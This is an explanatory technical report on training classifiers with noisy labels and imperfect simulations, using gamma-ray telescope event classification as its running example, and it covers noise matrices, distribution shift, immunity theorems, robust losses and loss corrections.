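# Training classifiers on noisy labels and imperfect simulations when the true labels are unavailable

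## Label noise and simulator mismatch defined

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. The usual theory assumes that the labels are right and that the training examples come from the same distribution as the ones the classifier will meet in use. Either assumption can fail. Label noise means that some of the recorded labels are wrong. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported rates of 8.0% to 38.5% wrong labels in real-world datasets. Simulator mismatch means that the training data come from a simulator whose output differs from real data. Both problems become much harder when nobody can obtain the real examples' true labels, also called the ground truth, because there is then nothing to check the classifier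 against.

### A telescope whose events nobody can label

Gamma-ray astronomy has both problems. When a high-energy gamma ray hits the atmosphere, it sets off a cascade of particles, many of which travel faster than light does in air. These particles give off Cherenkov radiation, a flash of bluish light that lasts a few nanoseconds, and a telescope on the ground photographs it. Cosmic rays, mostly protons and heavier atomic nuclei (together called hadrons), set off cascades too. Even for the brightest sources, hundreds to thousands of these background events trigger the telescope for every gamma ray, according to *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (Pagliaro and La Barbera, 2026). A classifier has to pick out the gamma rays from the images. Gamma rays tend to leave compact, elliptical images and hadrons patchy, irregular ones, but the two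 kinds overlap.

Nobody can tell the true label of a real image by looking at it, so astronomers normally use a simulator instead. A physicist chooses a particle, one program computes the cascade it produces, and a second computes what the mirrors and camera would record. The label is then correct by construction, but the image may not be realistic.

The other substitute is a crude proxy taken from real data. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (Pfahler, Bunse and Morik, 2021) used it for training in place of the simulator. The FACT telescope observes six equal patches of sky arranged in a ring. One patch, the On region, contains a known gamma-ray source such as the Crab Nebula, and the other five are Off regions. Every event from the On region is labeled "gamma ray" and every event from the Off regions "hadron". The images are real, but many of the labels are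 wrong because hadrons arrive from all directions and about a sixth of them land in the On region by chance.

### Loss, risk, posterior and threshold

Write $x$ for the features of an event (the image, or summary numbers such as its width and brightness), $y$ for its true label and $\tilde y$ for its recorded label. A loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Neural networks usually train on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded class. The risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss,

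$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

and training tries to minimise the average loss over the training examples as a stand-in for it. Under the 0-1 loss the risk is just the error rate.

The posterior, $\eta(x)=P(y=\text{gamma ray}\mid x)$, is the probability that an event with features $x$ is a gamma ray. The Bayes classifier always picks the class with the higher posterior, and no classifier can have a lower error rate. With two classes, it picks gamma ray when $\eta(x)$ is above a decision threshold of one half.

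A threshold of one half works poorly for a telescope. If 1% of events are gamma rays, a classifier that labels every event a hadron is right 99% of the time but finds no gamma rays. Astronomers instead train a model to produce a score between 0 and 1, called "gammaness", and choose the threshold separately. For example, Dell'aiera, Jacquemont and colleagues set it to keep 70% of simulated gamma rays at each energy (*Deep unsupervised domain adaptation applied to the Cherenkov Telescope Array Large-Sized Telescope*, 2023). Pagliaro and La Barbera warn that gammaness is generally not a calibrated probability, because its value depends on the mix of classes in the training sample. A model can therefore rank events well and still need a different threshold on new data.

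The subscript in the formula for the risk denotes the joint distribution of features and labels over which we take the expectation. With both label noise and simulator mismatch, the training data come from a different distribution.

### Three kinds of label noise

Each entry $T_{ij}=P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)$ of the noise matrix $T$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ is recorded as class $j$, so each row sums to 1. Noise is symmetric if every class has the same error rate and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. It is class-conditional if the rates depend only on the true class; some papers call this label-dependent or asymmetric noise. In Song and colleagues' example, a photograph of a dog is more likely to be labelled "cat" than "fish". Noise is instance-dependent if the rates also vary with the features, so that each $x$ has its own noise matrix.

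The On/Off labels illustrate how one might fill in the matrix. A hadron lands in the On region with a probability of about 1/6 (0.17) from geometry alone. The rate for gamma rays is unknown. Pfahler and colleagues assume only that the fraction landing in the Off regions is below 5/6, the value expected if gamma rays were spread evenly over all six regions. The 0.30 in the second row below is invented, as are the values for symmetric noise and for bright and faint images.

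| Kind of noise | Gamma ray recorded as gamma ray | Gamma ray recorded as hadron | Hadron recorded as gamma ray | Hadron recorded as hadron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Class-conditional (On/Off labels) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Instance-dependent, bright image | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Instance-dependent, faint image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

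When one class is rare, even modest noise rates can mean that most examples given its label are mislabelled. If 1,000 of 100,000 events are gamma rays, the rates in the second row put 700 gamma rays and 16,500 hadrons in the On region, so about 96% of the examples labelled "gamma ray" are hadrons.

Pfahler and colleagues treat their noise as class-conditional, which is probably only roughly true. Software estimates an event's direction from its image, less precisely when the image is faint, so gamma rays with faint images should be wrongly placed in the Off regions more often than those with bright images. The last two rows of the table describe this case.

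Label noise is also separate from ambiguity in the images themselves. Cosmic-ray electrons produce cascades practically identical to those of gamma rays, so a classifier will misclassify an electron about half the time even when it is correctly labeled as background. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, explicitly states that label noise adds to the uncertainty already created by the overlap of the classes.

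### Three ways a simulator can be wrong

The source is the distribution that supplies labelled training data, here the simulator. The target is the distribution on which the classifier will be used, here the real sky. Simulator mismatch is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of features and labels.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the posterior $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Dell'aiera and colleagues point out that simulations cover telescope pointing directions only on a predefined grid, whereas a real telescope can point anywhere. If the simulation is otherwise faithful and the direction is one of the features, the same image at the same direction implies the same class probabilities in simulated and real data. The simulation just has too few examples, or none, at some directions. If the direction is not one of the features,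 the posterior can change too, because the same image can imply different class probabilities at different angles. In practice, the fix is often to simulate many more directions. Grolleron, Plard and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Cherenkov Astronomy*, replaced simulations at a single angle of 20 degrees from the vertical with a large set covering every sky position within 38 degrees.

Label shift, also called target shift or prior probability shift, changes the class proportions while each class keeps its own feature distribution $P(x\mid y)$. The standard FACT classifier was trained on 240,000 simulated events, half of them gamma rays, but Pfahler and colleagues expect gamma rays to make up only 0.1% to 1% of the real data. Scott shows that such a change alters both the posterior and the overall distribution of features. Suppose the posterior probability that an image shows a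 gamma ray is 0.9 in the balanced simulation. Images like it are then nine times as common among gamma rays as among hadrons. If 1% of the real events are gamma rays, the odds are $9\times 1$ to 99, and the posterior falls to about 0.08.

Posterior drift means that $P(y\mid x)$ differs between source and target. Physicists cannot compute most collisions between hadrons and air nuclei from first principles, so they fit models to accelerator data, and the models disagree. Ohishi, Arbeletche and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of the uncertainty in the hadronic interaction models on the estimation*, compared four of these models using the same simulated telescope array. The predicted rate of background events that pass for gamma rays differed by up to a factor of 2. The main cause was neutral pions, which decay into gamma rays. When a proton transfers most of its energy to a neutral pion, the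 resulting cascade looks much like one started by a gamma ray. If a model predicts that gamma rays and hadrons produce a given image equally often, the posterior probability of a gamma ray is 1/2. If hadrons actually produce that image twice as often as predicted, the posterior for the same image is 1/3.

Scott reserves "posterior drift" for cases where the feature distribution stays the same and a higher true posterior always goes with a higher source posterior. This report uses the term more loosely, so label shift usually involves posterior drift too, and doubling the gamma-like hadrons slightly changes the feature distribution as well as the posterior. Real mismatches are usually mixtures. Air clarity varies with the weather, mirrors lose reflectivity, and night-sky light changes with the moon and the field of view, all of which distort the images of both classes. In 2026, Grolleron and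 colleagues still found clear differences between simulated and real data, chiefly in the night-sky background and pixel timing. The differences were largest in pixels that hold mostly noise.

### Label noise is a shift too

Researchers mostly developed the two subjects separately. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, building on Scott, treat the first as a case of the second. Let the source be the distribution of features with recorded labels, $(x,\tilde y)$, and the target the distribution of the same features with true labels, $(x,y)$. Mislabelling an image does nothing to the image, so the features have exactly the same distribution in both. Only the posterior changes. For two classes, with a fraction $p_+$ of gamma rays and a fraction $p_-$ of hadrons mislabelled, the posterior of the recorded label is

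$$\tilde\eta(x)=(1-p_+)\,\eta(x)+p_-\,(1-\eta(x)).$$

Under the invented On/Off rates, an image with a true gamma-ray posterior of 0.9 is labeled "gamma ray" about 65% of the time, and one with a true posterior of 0.6 only 49% of the time. A classifier that models the recorded labels perfectly and uses a threshold of one half therefore puts the second image in the wrong class.

Zhu and colleagues show that noise matrices and posterior drift are equivalent descriptions. Every noise matrix produces a drift in the posterior, and for any drift there is an instance-dependent noise matrix that produces it, such as one in which every row at $x$ equals the recorded labels' probabilities at $x$. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, also list label corruption as a special case of posterior drift.

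Both problems require inferring performance on one joint distribution from training on another. On/Off training uses real images with noisy labels, whereas a simulator produces correctly labelled images that are not quite realistic. Methods for one problem can carry over to the other, but only where their assumptions about how the distributions differ still hold. For instance, a method that assumes the distribution of features is unchanged is not justified when the training data come from a simulator.

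### What true labels are for, and when they are missing

People use true labels for training, model choice and testing, and "no true labels" can mean that they are missing for any of the three. Training fits the model. Model choice sets everything that training doesn't, such as the size of the network, when to stop training and the classification threshold. Testing measures how good the resulting model is.

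| Situation | Training | Choosing a model | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with noisy training labels | Noisy labels | Noisy labels, or a small set of true ones | True labels |
| One simulation standing in for real data | True labels, source only | True labels, source only | True labels of the altered simulation |
| Real telescope, simulated training data | True labels of simulated events | Simulated labels, or an indirect measure on real data | Indirect measure only |
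| Real telescope, On/Off training data | Noisy labels | Noisy labels | Indirect measure only |

Most published results come from the first two rows. A typical benchmark is CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs labeled by human annotators. In its worst version, about 40% of the labels are wrong, but researchers have the true labels and can measure accuracy against them. Dell'aiera and colleagues did something similar with simulations. They added artificial night-sky noise to one set, withheld its labels during training and used them for testing. This let them measure accuracy directly, but for a mismatch they had chosen.

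Real observations have no true labels, so Pfahler and colleagues report the significance of detection for their real data instead of accuracy. Significance measures how far the number of events classified as gamma rays in the On region exceeds the number expected from the Off regions. Dellaiera, Plard and colleagues (2024), in *Deep unsupervised domain adaptation applied to the Cherenkov Telescope Array Large-Sized Telescope*, used significance both to choose a threshold and to evaluate the result. They picked the gammaness threshold that gave the most significant detection of the Crab Nebula in one observation run, then measured the significance in the next run. Significance describes a whole sample, so it doesn't show whether a particular event was a gamma ray.

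### What unlimited data could settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited observable data, under stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Suppose 30% of the images of a certain shape are labeled "gamma ray". If the labels are all correct, 30% of those events are gamma rays. But 20% of the events in each true class could be mislabeled, in which case only a sixth of the events are gamma rays, since $0.8\times\tfrac16+0.2\times\tfrac56=0.3$. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same share of "gamma ray" labels. The true share becomes identifiable only with known noise rates or an assumption strong enough to determine them.

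Distribution shifts are also hard to identify without true labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which the feature distribution and the class proportions both stay fixed while the relation between features and classes changes. No method can detect this shift without labels from the target data.

Assumptions can make a quantity identifiable, but the resulting estimate can be wrong if they fail. Suppose a cut on the images passes 80% of simulated gamma rays and 10% of simulated hadrons, and 10.7% of real events pass it. If label shift is the only mismatch, 1% of the real events are gamma rays. But if the simulator is slightly off and real hadrons pass at 10.7%, the same count fits a sample with no gamma rays. Hadronic models disagree enough to make such an error plausible, which is one reason working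 telescopes estimate their leftover background from real observations of source-free sky.

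## When a classifier can ignore label noise

Even a large share of wrong labels can leave the best classifier unchanged. The clearest case is symmetric noise. Suppose there are $K$ classes, a fraction $\rho$ of the labels are wrong, and the errors fall evenly on the other $K-1$ classes. Write $\eta_j(x)$ for the true posterior of class $j$ and $\tilde\eta_j(x)$ for the probability that an example with features $x$ carries the label $j$. That label is either correct or an error on an example of some other class, so

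$$\tilde\eta_j(x)=(1-\rho)\,\eta_j(x)+\frac{\rho}{K-1}\big(1-\eta_j(x)\big)=\frac{\rho}{K-1}+\Big(1-\frac{K\rho}{K-1}\Big)\eta_j(x).$$

The noise multiplies every class's posterior by the same factor and adds the same constant. If the factor is positive, the class with the highest true posterior also has the highest recorded one. The factor is positive whenever $\rho<(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With ten classes and 80% noise, a picture that certainly shows a cat is labelled "cat" 20% of the time and each other class about 9% of the time, so "cat" is still the most likely label.

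Zhu and colleagues checked the limit by training a small neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while increasing the share of labels flipped at random. Accuracy on true labels was 99.0% without noise, 91.3% at 80% noise and 84.9% at 85%. At 90% noise it fell to 9.1%, about as good as guessing, because the factor is then zero and the labels carry no information. At 95% it was 0.1%, because the true class was then the least likely label.

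### Two immunity theorems

Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if the most probable recorded class is also the most probable true class at every $x$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a classifier trained on the noisy labels as if they were true can then still reach the lowest possible error rate. They proved two theorems about which noise matrices guarantee immunity.

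The first theorem applies when the classes are perfectly separable, meaning that the features always determine the true class. Immunity then holds exactly when the noise matrix at every $x$ is diagonally dominant, which here means only that each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. This is because if $x$ certainly belongs to class $i$, the recorded posterior is row $i$ of the matrix, so class $i$ has the highest recorded probability if and only if $T_{ii}$ is the largest entry in that row. The noise can be very uneven and depend on the features. For example, if people label dogs "dog" 40% of the time, "wolf" 35% and "cat" 25%, "dog" is still the most common label.

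The second theorem does not assume separability and requires immunity for every distribution of features and true labels. Only symmetric noise below the $(K-1)/K$ limit meets this requirement. The noise rate may vary with $x$, but at any given $x$ it must be the same for all true classes, with the errors spread evenly. This is because some images may be nearly tied between two classes, and noise that favours one of them even slightly can change which class appears more likely.

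Under the invented rates used earlier, the matrix for the telescope's On/Off labels is diagonally dominant, so the noise would be harmless if gamma rays and hadrons never looked alike. Because some do, a classifier that ignores the noise picks the less probable class for every event whose true posterior lies between 0.50 and 0.62, where the recorded posterior, $0.17+0.53\,\eta(x)$, is below one half. It still ranks the events correctly, because the recorded posterior increases with the true one. Lowering the threshold on the recorded posterior to about 0.44 would correct the decisions, but finding that threshold requires knowing the noise rates.

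### Relative signal strength

Immunity is a yes-or-no property, and it doesn't tell us how much data the learner needs. For that, Zhu and colleagues define the relative signal strength at $x$,

$$\mathcal M(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde\eta_i(x)-\tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i\eta_i(x)-\eta_j(x)},$$

where $0/0$ counts as infinity. For each class $j$, the denominator is that class's distance behind the leader under the true labels, and the numerator is the same distance under the noisy ones. The minimum picks out the rival whose gap has shrunk the most.

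Their example has three classes, with a true posterior of $(0,1,0)$ and a recorded posterior of $(0.3,0.6,0.1)$. The second class has the highest probability in both. The first class trails it by 1 under the true labels and by $0.6-0.3=0.3$ under the noisy ones, a ratio of 0.3. The third trails it by 1 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.5. Comparing the second class with itself gives $0/0$, which is excluded, so the relative signal strength is the smaller of the other two ratios, 0.3. If the noise had given a different class the highest probability, the relative signal strength would have been zero.

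With two classes, the formula for signal strength reduces to $(\tilde\eta-\tfrac12)/(\eta-\tfrac12)$, or zero if that is negative. An On/Off image with a true posterior of 0.9 has a recorded posterior of about 0.65 and a signal strength of 0.37. The signal strength is zero for an image with a true posterior of 0.6. Under symmetric noise, every image has the same signal strength, which equals the factor $1-K\rho/(K-1)$ from the first formula. For ten classes, this factor is 0.56 at 40% noise and 0.11 at 80%.

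### What more data can and cannot fix

The excess error of a classifier is its error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier. Consider all problems in which at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples have a relative signal strength of $\kappa$ or less. Zhu and colleagues show that for any learning method that sees only $n$ noisy examples, the worst such problem gives an expected excess error of at least

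$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon+\frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. They then consider the simplest method available, which picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. Its expected excess error is at most

$$\epsilon+\frac{c'}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $V$ measures how flexible the set of candidate classifiers is. This assumes that the set contains the best classifier for the noisy labels.

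No amount of data removes the first term. In the worst case, the noisy labels of those examples carry no information about their true classes, so the learner must guess among $K$ classes and is wrong $(K-1)/K$ of the time. With ten classes and $\epsilon=4\%$, this adds 3.6 percentage points to the error rate. The second term shrinks with more data, but slowly when the signal is weak. At 80% symmetric noise among ten classes, $1/\kappa$ is 9, so the same guarantee requires about 81 times as many examples as with true labels.

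The two bounds nearly match, so no method can do much better in the worst case than one that ignores the noise. But this worst case is taken over all noise of a given strength, whatever its form. Someone who knows the form can do better, as the adjusted On/Off threshold shows. The result suggests that a noise-handling method is only worth using if it makes extra assumptions about the noise.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

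In practice, ignoring the noise usually works badly for large neural networks, because they can memorise the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained only a linear classifier on the noisy labels. They froze DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and used it to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They then fitted logistic regression to these numbers and the noisy labels, and chose its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels too. Earlier methods had also started from features learned without labels. Contrast to Divide, for example, passed them to a noise-handling algorithm, as *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) recounts, a step that Zhu and colleagues left out.

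They tested the linear classifier on CIFAR-10N and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100N. The strongest competitor was ProMix, which trains a network while sorting trustworthy labels from suspect ones. On the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, of which 40% are wrong, the linear classifier reached 95.71% accuracy, compared with 96.34% for ProMix. The linear classifier led on all four less noisy versions of CIFAR-10N, and on CIFAR-100N it reached 83.17%, compared with 73.79% for ProMix.

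The comparison is uneven because ProMix did not use DINOv2. In their appendix, Zhu and colleagues fit the same linear classifier to weaker features, which helps separate the effect of the features from the effect of the method. ResNet-50 in the table is an older image network.

| Features or method | CIFAR-10, true labels | CIFAR-10N "Worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw pixels | 41.37% | 38.43% | 16.61% |
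| Linear, ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs | 90.17% | 85.32% | 62.89% |
| Linear, ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images without labels | 92.48% | 87.84% | 57.95% |
| Linear, DINOv2 | 99.25% | 95.71% | 83.17% |
| ProMix | not given | 96.34% | 73.79% |

With either ResNet-50, the linear classifier scores at least 8 points below ProMix on both benchmarks, so the record on CIFAR-100N is due to DINOv2's features. The method contributes by losing little of the features' quality to label noise. On "Worst", all four linear classifiers score 3 to 5 points lower than with true labels.

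Freezing DINOv2 made the classifier much less sensitive to label noise. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained a small version of DINOv2 itself on the labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 96.09% to 98.23% with true labels but fell from 91.14% to 67.42% with the "Worst" ones.

*XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later method, also used DINOv2, but only to find each image's nearest neighbours, which helped it judge the image's label. Its classifier was a smaller network trained on the images, and it scored 96.4% on "Worst" and 74.2% on CIFAR-100N, barely above ProMix. That fits the view that the jump on CIFAR-100N came from classifying with DINOv2's features directly.

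Human errors also seem to be a kind of noise that the method tolerates fairly well. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the noise changes the most probable class for at most 4% of the CIFAR-10N images, even though 40% of the "Worst" labels are wrong. This agrees with the 3.5 points that the classifier lost, but the agreement is weak evidence because they made the estimate by comparing linear classifiers trained on the same features with true and noisy labels. Results with artificial noise show more directly that the kind of noise matters. With half the labels wrong, the DINOv2 classifier scored 99.11% when the noise was symmetric and 74.67% when it depended on the image.

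### Where frozen features are not enough

A linear classifier trained on frozen features can still memorise wrong labels. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, fitted linear classifiers to frozen features from EfficientNet-B0, another image network, using only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 40% symmetric noise and default settings, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 49.0%. Each image had 1,280 features, enough for a linear model to fit many of the wrong labels. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) brought accuracy back to about 86%, but Wang and Zhang chose its strength using 1,000 images with true labels, which someone with only noisy labels does not have. Zhu and colleagues managed without true labels, but their training set was much larger.

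Medical images have given worse results. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, tested eight methods on frozen DINOv2 features of skin photographs. The most common of the eight diagnoses appears 54 times as often as the rarest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average over classes of the share of examples classified correctly. At 40% symmetric noise, the linear classifier fell from 62.2% to 40.9%, the lowest of the eight methods. The best method, which penalises the model for drifting from its early predictions, reached 55.6%. The immunity theorems for symmetric noise don't rule out this drop, because they apply to the ordinary error rate. Balanced accuracy gives a rare disease the same weight as a common one, and the few correct labels of a rare disease are easily outnumbered by cases of common diseases mislabelled as the rare one.

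Features that perform better with clean labels are not always more robust to label noise. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared networks that started from different pre-trained weights. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, ranked X-rays best with clean labels but kept only 86.3% of its score at 40% label noise, while DINOv2 kept 90.2%.

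### Why immunity does not cover the usual losses

The theory above uses the 0-1 loss, which counts errors. Networks aren't trained on this loss directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors the same, so the training algorithm has no gradient to follow. Logistic regression instead minimises a smooth substitute, cross-entropy. This leads to the same decisions as counting errors if the model is flexible enough to reproduce the recorded posterior exactly. With a less flexible model, even symmetric noise can severely reduce accuracy.

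Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved this and later restated the result in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021). They consider a linear classifier with weights $v$ that uses the sign of $v\cdot x$ to predict the class $y$, coded as $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $z=y\,(v\cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. Their theorem covers every smooth convex loss $\phi(z)$ that never increases with the margin, slopes downward at zero and approaches zero for large margins. These include the logistic loss and the exponential loss behind AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm, which combines many weak classifiers into one. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset of three distinct points that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but minimising the loss on noisy labels gives a classifier that is wrong half the time.

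Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, write out the points. All have the true label $+1$. One is at $(1,0)$, two coincide at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$ and one is at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$, with $\gamma$ small. The weights $v=(1,0)$ classify all four correctly. Now flip 10% of the labels, take $\gamma=0.01$ and use the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. The minimum is near $v=(2.3,\,18.8)$, which gives these results:

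| Point | Share of the data | $v\cdot x$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1/4 | 2.3 | right |
| $(0.01,-0.01)$ | 1/2 | −0.17 | wrong |
| $(0.01,0.05)$ | 1/4 | 0.96 | right |

Without noise, the first weight could grow until every margin was large. The flipped copies of $(1,0)$ prevent this because a large first weight would give them a very high loss, so the weight stays near 2. The remaining points are so close to the origin that only a large second weight can change their margins much. Raising the second weight increases the margin of $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ five times as much as it reduces the margin of each of the other two points, so the total loss falls even though those two points, half the data, end up misclassified.

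The failure requires both a convex loss and a restricted model. Many later papers attributed it to convexity, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which a boosting algorithm with a non-convex loss coped better. But Mansour and colleagues kept the convex losses and the general boosting recipe, replaced the linear classifier with others, such as decision trees, and proved that boosting then finds the best predictor on the same points at any noise level below one half. The role of the restricted model also explains why logistic regression could do well on DINOv2 features, because a linear model is a small restriction when the features already separate the classes well.

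### Losses that keep their minimum

Another remedy is to change the loss so that noise cannot move its minimum, whatever the model. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant, $\sum_{k}\ell(f(x),k)=C$, for every prediction. Under symmetric noise, the risk measured on noisy labels is then

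$$\tilde R(f)=(1-\rho)R(f)+\frac{\rho}{K-1}\big(C-R(f)\big)=\frac{C\rho}{K-1}+\Big(1-\frac{K\rho}{K-1}\Big)R(f).$$

The factor from the start of this section also applies to the risk of a whole classifier. When the noise rate is below the $(K-1)/K$ limit, the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest true risk, even when the choice is restricted to linear classifiers. For class-conditional noise, Ghosh and colleagues need stronger assumptions, namely a diagonally dominant noise matrix, a bound on the loss, and a classifier in the model class whose true risk is zero.

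Mean absolute error is symmetric, unlike cross-entropy. If a network gives probability $p$ to the recorded class, its mean absolute error is $1-p$, up to a constant factor. However, networks trained with this loss fit the data slowly. The gradient with respect to the recorded class's logit has magnitude $1-p$ under cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ under mean absolute error, up to the same factor. An untrained network with 100 classes starts near $p=0.01$, where the magnitude is 0.99 for cross-entropy and about 0.01 for mean absolute error. Examples with low $p$ therefore barely affect training under mean absolute error. That is useful if their labels are wrong, but early in training nearly all examples have low $p$.

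Generalised cross-entropy, $(1-p^q)/q$, is a compromise between cross-entropy, which it approaches as $q$ goes to 0, and mean absolute error, which it equals at $q=1$. Its pull is $p^q(1-p)$, or about 0.1 in the same example with $q=0.5$. The loss is not exactly symmetric for $q$ below 1, so the guarantee above does not hold there.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) compared these losses on networks trained from scratch. The noise in the table is symmetric.

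| Loss | CIFAR-10, true labels | CIFAR-10, 60% noise | CIFAR-100, true labels | CIFAR-100, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.45% | 51.88% | 77.25% | 29.03% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.80% | 77.27% | 16.74% | 3.78% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.48% | 56.30% | 61.37% | 46.31% |

Mean absolute error works as the theory predicts with ten classes, but a network trained with it barely learns with a hundred. It also did worse than cross-entropy when the noise mostly confused similar classes, scoring 58.72% on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, where cross-entropy scored 75.43%. The guarantee for such noise assumes a true risk of zero, and the network never came close to that.

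One convex loss, the symmetric "unhinged" loss $1-z$, escapes the Long-Servedio theorem because it falls without limit as the margin grows, which the theorem's conditions exclude. Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, its multi-class version is the only convex symmetric loss. But Long and Servedio found separable data on which the unhinged loss gives a linear classifier that is wrong half the time even without noise. Minimising the loss just points the weights towards the average of $y\,x$, so a few distant points can outweigh many near ones. Robustness in this sense guarantees only that noise does not make the classifier worse, which is of little use if the classifier is already bad.

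Lemire Paquin and colleagues got their best results on human label errors by mixing the unhinged loss with mean absolute error. The mixture reached 81.28% on "Worst" and 59.41% on CIFAR-100N. These scores were 1 and 3 points above the best earlier loss they tested, but far below the linear classifier on DINOv2. Zhu and colleagues also tried robust losses on the DINOv2 features. With true labels on CIFAR-100, mean absolute error reached 90.68%, against 92.85% for cross-entropy, so the slow fitting nearly disappeared. The sigmoid loss, another robust loss, scored 96.66% on "Worst", ahead of both cross-entropy and ProMix, but was about a point behind cross-entropy on CIFAR-100N.

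## Correcting for label noise with estimated noise rates

Knowing the noise rates makes it possible to undo their effect on a classifier, even where the noise has changed which class looks most likely. Lowering the threshold for the On/Off labels was one such correction. The rates are hard to find because noisy labels alone do not determine them.

The earlier formula for the recorded posterior with two classes extends to any number. Under class-conditional noise, summing over the possible true classes gives

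$$\tilde\eta_j(x)=\sum_i T_{ij}\,\eta_i(x),\qquad\text{or in matrix form}\qquad \tilde\eta(x)=T^{\top}\eta(x).$$

If $T$ has an inverse, multiplying the recorded posterior by $(T^{\top})^{-1}$ recovers the true one.

### Changing the threshold

Suppose that 30% of the positives carry the label "negative" and 10% of the negatives carry the label "positive". The recorded posterior of the positive class is then

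$$\tilde\eta(x)=0.7\,\eta(x)+0.1\,(1-\eta(x))=0.1+0.6\,\eta(x).$$

When the true label is positive with probability 0.5, the recorded label is positive with probability 0.4, so 0.4 is the right threshold for a model of the recorded labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows that the threshold for noise rates $p_+$ and $p_-$ is $(1-p_++p_-)/2$.

Natarajan and colleagues reach the same decisions by weighting the errors. Let $\alpha$ be the corrected threshold. Each example labelled positive that the classifier calls negative gets weight $1-\alpha$, here 0.6, and each example labelled negative that it calls positive gets weight $\alpha$, or 0.4. They prove that this weighted error on the noisy labels equals a constant plus $(1-p_+-p_-)/2$ times the true error rate. The classifier with the lowest weighted error therefore has the lowest true error rate,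 even if the choice is restricted to a class such as linear classifiers. When the noise rates are unknown, they suggest tuning $\alpha$ by cross-validation. But the plain error rate on noisy labels can't be used to choose $\alpha$, because it is lowest at a threshold of one half on the recorded posterior.

### Changing the loss

The other approach of Natarajan and colleagues builds a new loss whose average over the noise equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Write $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ for the loss that a given prediction would have if the true label were positive or negative, and $L_+$ and $L_-$ for the new losses on the two recorded labels. A true positive keeps its label 70% of the time and a true negative 90% of the time, so we need

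$$0.7L_++0.3L_-=\ell_+,\qquad 0.1L_++0.9L_-=\ell_-.$$

The solution is $L_+=1.5\,\ell_+-0.5\,\ell_-$ and $L_-=\tfrac76\ell_--\tfrac16\ell_+$. For general noise rates,

$$L_+=\frac{(1-p_-)\,\ell_+-p_+\,\ell_-}{1-p_+-p_-},\qquad L_-=\frac{(1-p_+)\,\ell_--p_-\,\ell_+}{1-p_+-p_-}.$$

The equality holds for each prediction separately, so it holds however restricted the model is. On Long and Servedio's three points, the corrected logistic loss has the same expected value as the ordinary logistic loss on true labels, and with enough data a linear classifier trained on it would separate the points. The correction does require a larger sample. The error bound contains a factor $1/(1-p_+-p_-)$, which is 1.7 here and grows without limit as the sum of the two noise rates approaches 1.

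*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza et al., 2016) extended this to any number of classes. Its backward correction multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by $T^{-1}$. Its forward correction leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by $T^{\top}$ before comparing them with the labels. In our example, if the network gives the positive class a probability $p$, training compares $0.1+0.6p$ with the recorded label. The fit is best when $0.1+0.6p$ equals the recorded posterior, which happens when $p$ equals the true posterior. After training, the user drops the matrix and applies the usual threshold to $p$.

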